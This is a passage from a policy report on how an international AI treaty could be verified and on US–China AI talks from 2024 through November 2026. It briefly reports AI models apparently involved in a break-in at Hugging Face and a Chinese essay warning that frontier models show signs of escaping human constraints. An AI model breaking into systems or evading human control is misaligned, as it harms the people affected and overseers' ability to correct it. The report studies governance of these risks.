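The most thorough method is to build the checks into the chips, which would sign a record of what they ran or block forbidden work. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024 alone, and flaws in finished hardware often can't be repaired. Replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion, and replacing all 20.2 million frontier chips at the same price per chip would cost about $600 billion.

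### Keeping secrets during an inspection

A country won't admit inspectors who might leave with its best model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard. The developer sends its encrypted data there, and the inspecting side sends its tests. The centre's computers check the data against its hashes to confirm that it is genuine, then run the tests and release only the verdict.

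However, each side must trust the machines in that building, and neither can look inside a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Older and simpler chips are easier to examine, and the two countries could make them together. They could also take apart a random sample. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for supervising the people involved, since officials from the inspected country accompany the inspectors everywhere.

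### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Training a frontier model takes many people, any of whom might reveal a violation. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. An agreement could guarantee employees regular private meetings with inspectors, offer rewards for reporting violations and let inspectors question staff about a narrow list of subjects. Intelligence agencies could also look for evidence without anyone's permission. Baker and colleagues think governments could use these methods soonest, because they require no new technology.

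If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94%. The real chance is lower, because a government would choose loyal people, watch them and threaten their families. Automation lowers it further. If AI agents did most of the work and only 30 people knew about the project, the same calculation gives 26%. Inspectors might therefore lose some of their best sources around the time AI research became most dangerous.

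People would matter most for enforcing limits on research, because research can be done without a large machine that a satellite could see. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify such limits. Some are meant to find secret projects, and others to monitor organisations that have declared high-risk work or to check how declared chips are used. The paper ranks the methods only by informal judgement, so it is better evidence that governments have options than that those options work.

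### What is ready and what is not

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity records | Usable now | Miss most sites below about 10,000 H100s |
| Visits by inspectors | Usable now | Need many staff and expose secrets |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable now | Nobody knows how reliable they would be |
| Location checks by signal delay | Need some engineering | Depend on the chip's key staying secret |
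| Network recorders | Perhaps several months for a device, longer for a full system | Unsolved problems in analysing the data |
| Security features on existing chips | On some leading chips now | Capable states could probably break them |
| New meters and locks inside chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread | Most older chips would lack them |

Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the chip might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy, while Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around them until engineers had made substantial progress. These estimates are compatible because a device can be deployed before it is secure. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, but it would monitor only one cable and would not have been tested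 against hostile governments trying to break it. Precise monitoring might need a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

Harack and colleagues estimate that governments could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. After five years of such effort, they think rules for data centres would be verifiable, a shared system for detecting AI emergencies might be, and detailed rules for AI-controlled weapons mostly still would not be. These estimates assume difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly and militaries keep many uses secret.

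The five years are counted from the start of a serious effort. Baker and colleagues counted only $4.1 million of grants in 2024 for one leading approach, and an expected $2–10 million in 2025 for hardware methods more generally. Diplomats and engineers can work at the same time, so starting the engineering early is the cheapest way to save time. For example, if a treaty takes three years to negotiate and its verification takes five to build, starting both today means the agreement can be working in five years. If the engineers wait until the treaty is signed, it will take eight.

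While negotiators were still arguing over the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries held trial inspections at their own chemical plants, and what they learned shaped the rules. The United States could run similar trials at American data centres now without asking China for anything.

### Whether arms control fits AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that none of this will make traditional arms control work for AI. Their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) places AI in a "dead zone" where verification faces two difficulties. Military and civilian AI look nearly identical, so inspectors must look closely to tell them apart. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close inspection reveals far more than the inspectors need to know. Nuclear power has only the first difficulty,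 since an IAEA inspector inside a reactor learns almost nothing about the country's army or banks.

They propose an "AI cartel" instead, in which leading states and companies would agree to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware or adding digital markers. They point to rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s, missiles and space launchers looked alike. Later the superpowers put their missiles in remote underground silos and kept their space launchers above ground, so that satellites could easily tell them apart. Companies might join the cartel to win government contracts and avoid losing access to markets. The cartel could help prevent a drone arms race, but it would not slow down a company training a superintelligence for civilian customers.

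Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite conclusion about superintelligence. They argue that a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI and would not yet be part of the economy, and that verification has historically worked under those conditions. Those conditions fit a separate government project better than they fit AI development today. OpenAI and Anthropic develop their most advanced models as commercial products, on the same kinds of chips that serve their customers, so an inspector today could not tell a superintelligence project from commercial work by looking at the building.

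Vaynman and Volpe's weakest claim is that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on specialised factories. They cite DeepSeek, which built competitive models despite American chip restrictions, but DeepSeek still relied on chips from the few factories that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. Because so few factories make these chips, AI hardware is easier to track than the ingredients of most weapons, though tracking it does much less to stop the theft of a finished model.

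The two sides are largely describing different agreements. A limit on compute requires inspectors to count chips and measure electricity, which reveals fairly little about anyone's algorithms or war plans. Rules about what a model may do require them to test the model, and rules for AI weapons require them to enter military bases. The dead zone is a weak objection to a compute limit, a moderate one to rules about what a model may do if the neutral data centre works, and a strong one to rules for AI weapons.

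Two older treaties support this distinction. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments allow inspections in a large civilian industry full of trade secrets, although they needed 13 years of talks to agree on how. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, ran an enormous secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades. A biological weapon needs little more than a laboratory, some skilled people and information. AI will become more like biology in this respect if it moves from giant data centres towards efficient methods that run on ordinary computers.

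Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. These models are far smaller than frontier ones, but the technique weakens any verification system that relies on finding large buildings.

The choke points may not last either. If chip companies started designing new meters and locks today, the devices would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China may be making many of its own chips, in which case inspectors would have to work in Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement at home. For chips made and installed in the same country, the whole agreement would depend on those checks.

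## What US–China talks have produced since 2024

The United States and China have announced no negotiations on a treaty to limit AI development. Since 2024 they have produced matching statements about nuclear weapons, a government dialogue, and plans for a channel to report AI incidents. They have also reached an understanding about military decisions at a meeting, but China's official account of that meeting doesn't mention it. None of these would stop a company in either country from training a more capable model.

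### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and published no joint statement. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames a mismatch between the American technical experts, who came to discuss the most extreme risks, and the Chinese foreign policy experts, who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Singer works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank.

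In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give much the same account and warn that it could happen again. They mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's top leaders, to the next round. He would bring political authority, but the talks would still need people who know how to test a model.

In November 2024, at a summit in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander stress that this was not a formal agreement. Each government thought the restraint sensible for its own reasons, and neither made it conditional on the other's. They negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Such a statement gives neither side anything to verify, but an accusation of cheating also can't make it collapse.

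The leaders took no further step on AI for 18 months. MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. President Trump met Xi in Beijing five weeks later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping such models away from non-state actors. A Chinese spokesman was vaguer on 19 May, saying only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, and that the two countries should promote AI's development as well as improve its governance (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

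### The Washington summit

Xi's visit to Washington in late September produced the clearest results so far. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel, along with faster work on communications for military crises.

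The promised dialogue took four months to get a name and a deadline. The channel may have moved faster, since Bessent focused on it in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

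OpenAI was slow to trace the July break-in at Hugging Face to its own models. A government can't warn another about an incident it hasn't heard of, so a useful channel would need rules that make companies report to their own governments first. It would also need a definition of an incident, or either side could decide that an embarrassing one didn't count. If the countries settle these details, they could use the channel for regular incident reports as well as emergencies. Those reports would be a start toward the confidential reports on dangerous systems that Scher and colleagues include as an early step in their plan for a halt.

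According to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Since the new term refers to AI in general, a channel for "super intelligence incidents" could cover anything from a faulty chatbot to a model that has escaped its developer's control.

The leaders also disagreed in public about how much restraint AI needs. Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins". He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

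### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting lasted an hour, and they also had trade, farm products, Iran and Taiwan to discuss.

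Headlines about the result seemed to contradict each other, as in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Both reflect things Trump said that day. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition". He told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, but that AI's harmful aspects needed careful management, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026).

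These statements are compatible, because Trump objects to worldwide rules that could hold American companies back but is willing to discuss a few safeguards with China. The phrase "agreed on minimum guardrails" overstates the result, since the leaders agreed that guardrails would be good but didn't choose any.

A day later, Bessent made the more specific claim that Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans. He counts this understanding among the trip's major achievements in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, reprinted in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention such an understanding.

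| Subject | Trump and Bessent | Official Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Both leaders want minimum guardrails and will work on reasonable rules | Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks |
| Military use | Humans must always take part in military decisions | Nothing specific, though Xi says AI must always remain under human control |
| Cooperation | Both leaders have a strong interest in super intelligence | Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence |
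| Next step | None named for AI | An "action plan" for the whole relationship, with no AI measures listed |

Also in the Chinese account, Xi uses the term "artificial intelligence" and only Trump uses "super intelligence", two months after they supposedly agreed on the new term. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also finds no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese account.

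China has not confirmed the military understanding that Bessent described, so we have only one government's description of the conversation. His account is plausible, because it fits Xi's remark about human control and Beijing has accepted the same principle for nuclear weapons. But Bessent gave two versions. In one, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, no "major military operation" starts without a human. A drone that chose its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour is involved in every strike but may have little control over any of them.

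### The record and the calendar

The table leaves out trade and other subjects. None of the results is a treaty, and the published accounts describe no penalties or inspections.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Confirmed by | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | None published | – | 6 months |
| Peru, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both | 6 months |
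| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments will hold a dialogue | Both | 18 months |
| Washington, September 2026 | A named dialogue and a channel for incidents | Both | 4 months |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should take part in military decisions | Bessent | 2 months |

The pace has picked up, but mainly because the presidents now meet more often. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. Trade will probably come first. The two governments have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. On AI, the most useful results would be modest, such as a list of incidents that each side must report, a date for a meeting of technical experts, or a Chinese statement that matches Bessent's.

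None of this has yet led to treaty negotiations. If the September dialogue counted as their start, a treaty that moved at the median pace of the eight successful agreements compared earlier would be signed in the second half of 2029, with inspections in 2032, well after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. But the dialogue probably shouldn't count, because its stated purpose is to exchange views. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep it to that purpose and would leave limits on AI development to any separate talks that are held.

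### Whether a US lead brings China to the table

Bessent said in May that China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead. If he is right, faster US progress makes an agreement more likely, so people who want a slowdown should welcome a larger lead.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, thinks Anthropic's Mythos model was at least part of the reason for the momentum before the Beijing summit. Chinese officials first dismissed the model as hype or as an excuse to deny them access. Later they worried that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Anthropic had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. These concerns gave Beijing its own reason to want rules on misuse and a way to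 communicate in a crisis.

But the record gives little support to the idea that a bigger US lead produces more cooperation. The United States was probably further ahead in May 2024, when the Geneva talks failed, than in May 2026, when the Beijing summit succeeded. In July 2026, Kimi K3 led many observers to believe the gap had shrunk again, and two months later China agreed to more than it had in May. The record fits better with the idea that governments negotiate when an AI capability frightens them, especially if they are vulnerable to it. Mythos frightened the US government too, and Trump signed his order on testing models in June.

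This complicates the arguments for both faster and slower progress. American progress helped create the fear that restarted the talks, so acceleration may shorten the wait for an agreement. But it does so by creating the danger first, and an accident or a public demonstration might have had the same effect with a smaller US lead.

Nuclear talks suggest that a US lead may make China less willing to accept limits. The United States is believed to have more than 5,000 warheads and China more than 600. Trump has asked China to join a new arms treaty, but China has less reason to accept limits while its arsenal is so much smaller, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear risks in Shenzhen without a major breakthrough. China is willing to talk while it is behind but not to stay behind, so it would also object to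 an AI agreement that froze each country at its present level. It would object less to a ceiling that neither country had reached.

### Whether racing and chip controls destroy trust

Critics of racing predict nearly the opposite. Jeffrey Ding, for instance, expects stricter chip controls to undermine cooperation on safety. The record doesn't support the strongest form of this claim. The Biden administration tightened its chip rules in October 2023, and Xi agreed to AI talks the next month. The Trump administration restricted China's access to rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xi still called for closer coordination on AI and met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

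The controls have still done some damage. The Chinese delegation wanted to discuss them in Geneva, and the disagreement contributed to the failure of those talks. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the November rule to test the limits of the current thaw. If China retaliates by withholding rare earths, the trade dispute could derail AI talks.

The larger problem with this evidence is that the two countries' agreements so far require little trust. China loses nothing if the United States secretly ignores a call for minimum guardrails, but it could lose a great deal if American inspectors used their visits to a Chinese data centre to learn which chips to restrict next. The two countries have managed to talk while chip controls are in place, but whether inspections could work under the same controls is unknown because nobody has tried them.

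Racing may harm the prospects for an agreement more than the chip controls do. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On this view, the countries can cooperate on a hotline or advice on testing, but not on the pace of AI development, because that would affect who is ahead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

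### Trading chips for safety

China wants better access to American chips, and many Americans want China to take more care with AI, so the two countries could trade one for the other. Singer argues that the United States should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. He also thinks a grand bargain to end the AI rivalry is neither realistic nor desirable. He would rather the two governments discuss the extreme risks that each has its own reasons to control, starting with how to test models for those risks.

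Singer thinks this has become possible because China now takes those risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark of Anthropic found its results similar to his company's. Both sides should still withhold some information, such as the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from models and biological knowledge that could make a weapon easier to build.

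His Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan calls this approach acting in "parallel". Each country adopts the precautions it considers worthwhile and tells the other what it has learned. People who disagree about much else support keeping chips out of the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants tighter export controls as well as agreements that would somewhat constrain AI development in both countries. He doesn't think the controls would prevent cooperation on safety.

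There are also practical reasons not to trade chips for safety measures. China would keep the chips if it later dropped the measures, and American officials would struggle to check what Chinese developers did in the meantime. A government that learned it could win concessions by taking precautions might also delay ones it would have taken anyway.

Few people argue openly for selling China chips in exchange for promises. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society comes closest, though he doesn't propose it himself. He argues in the DigiChina forum that using supply chains as weapons has become a dead end, because every control invites retaliation. He thinks Mythos created a need for guardrails, crisis channels and cooperation on defence, and says Washington should at least consider giving China some protection against AI-assisted attacks on its infrastructure. He knows this would be unpopular; MacCarthy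 and Schonander quote him as calling Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive".

The best argument for some kind of bargain is that parallel action can't produce a slowdown. Parallel action works for precautions each country would take anyway, such as keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons. But a country that slows down gives up part of its position, and will usually do so only if its rival gives up something too. An agreement on pace will eventually require negotiation, and China, which has far fewer chips than the US, will probably ask for more of them.

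H200s may not be worth much in such a negotiation. According to Lee, Beijing held up earlier purchases while officials argued over whether American chips would make China more dependent. Access to rented chips abroad might be worth more, and the United States could cut it off if China broke its word. Washington has now restricted that access without any public Chinese commitment on AI in return. It could still offer to relax the rule, but an offer generous enough to win a real concession would also shorten the American lead.

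### What China says it wants

China officially favours international rules on AI. In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should share governance rules and technical standards, and his government has proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. At home, China's economic planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

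*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Although the essay is not policy, it is better evidence of official concern than a summit speech, because the journal's main readers are Party members, whom China has no diplomatic reason to impress.

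There are several reasons not to take China's official position at face value. Lee expects Beijing to pursue guardrails and faster innovation together, because it sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead. Its reluctance to buy H200s suggests it is planning for a long contest. A country that is behind also benefits from worldwide rules that slow the leader, so China might support such rules even if it thought the danger was small.

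China's approach to open models is even harder to reconcile with Xi's words. Almost all Chinese models are open-weight. A developer can't recall such a model or restore safeguards that a user has removed, so it is not obvious how it could "always" remain under human control. MacCarthy and Schonander advise the United States not to press China on this, since Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold back its companies. They are probably right about the reaction. But if China withheld a dangerous model's weights, it would have to give something up, and that would be far stronger evidence of its commitment than another speech.

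Even if Chinese leaders are sincerely alarmed, they might not hold back. A leader who believes an intelligence explosion is possible has a strong reason to want an agreement, but an equally strong reason not to be the only one who waits. In the earlier payoff table, a country that put the risk of catastrophe at 30% still did better by racing if it expected its rival to race, and Trump has given Xi little reason to expect the US to do anything else.
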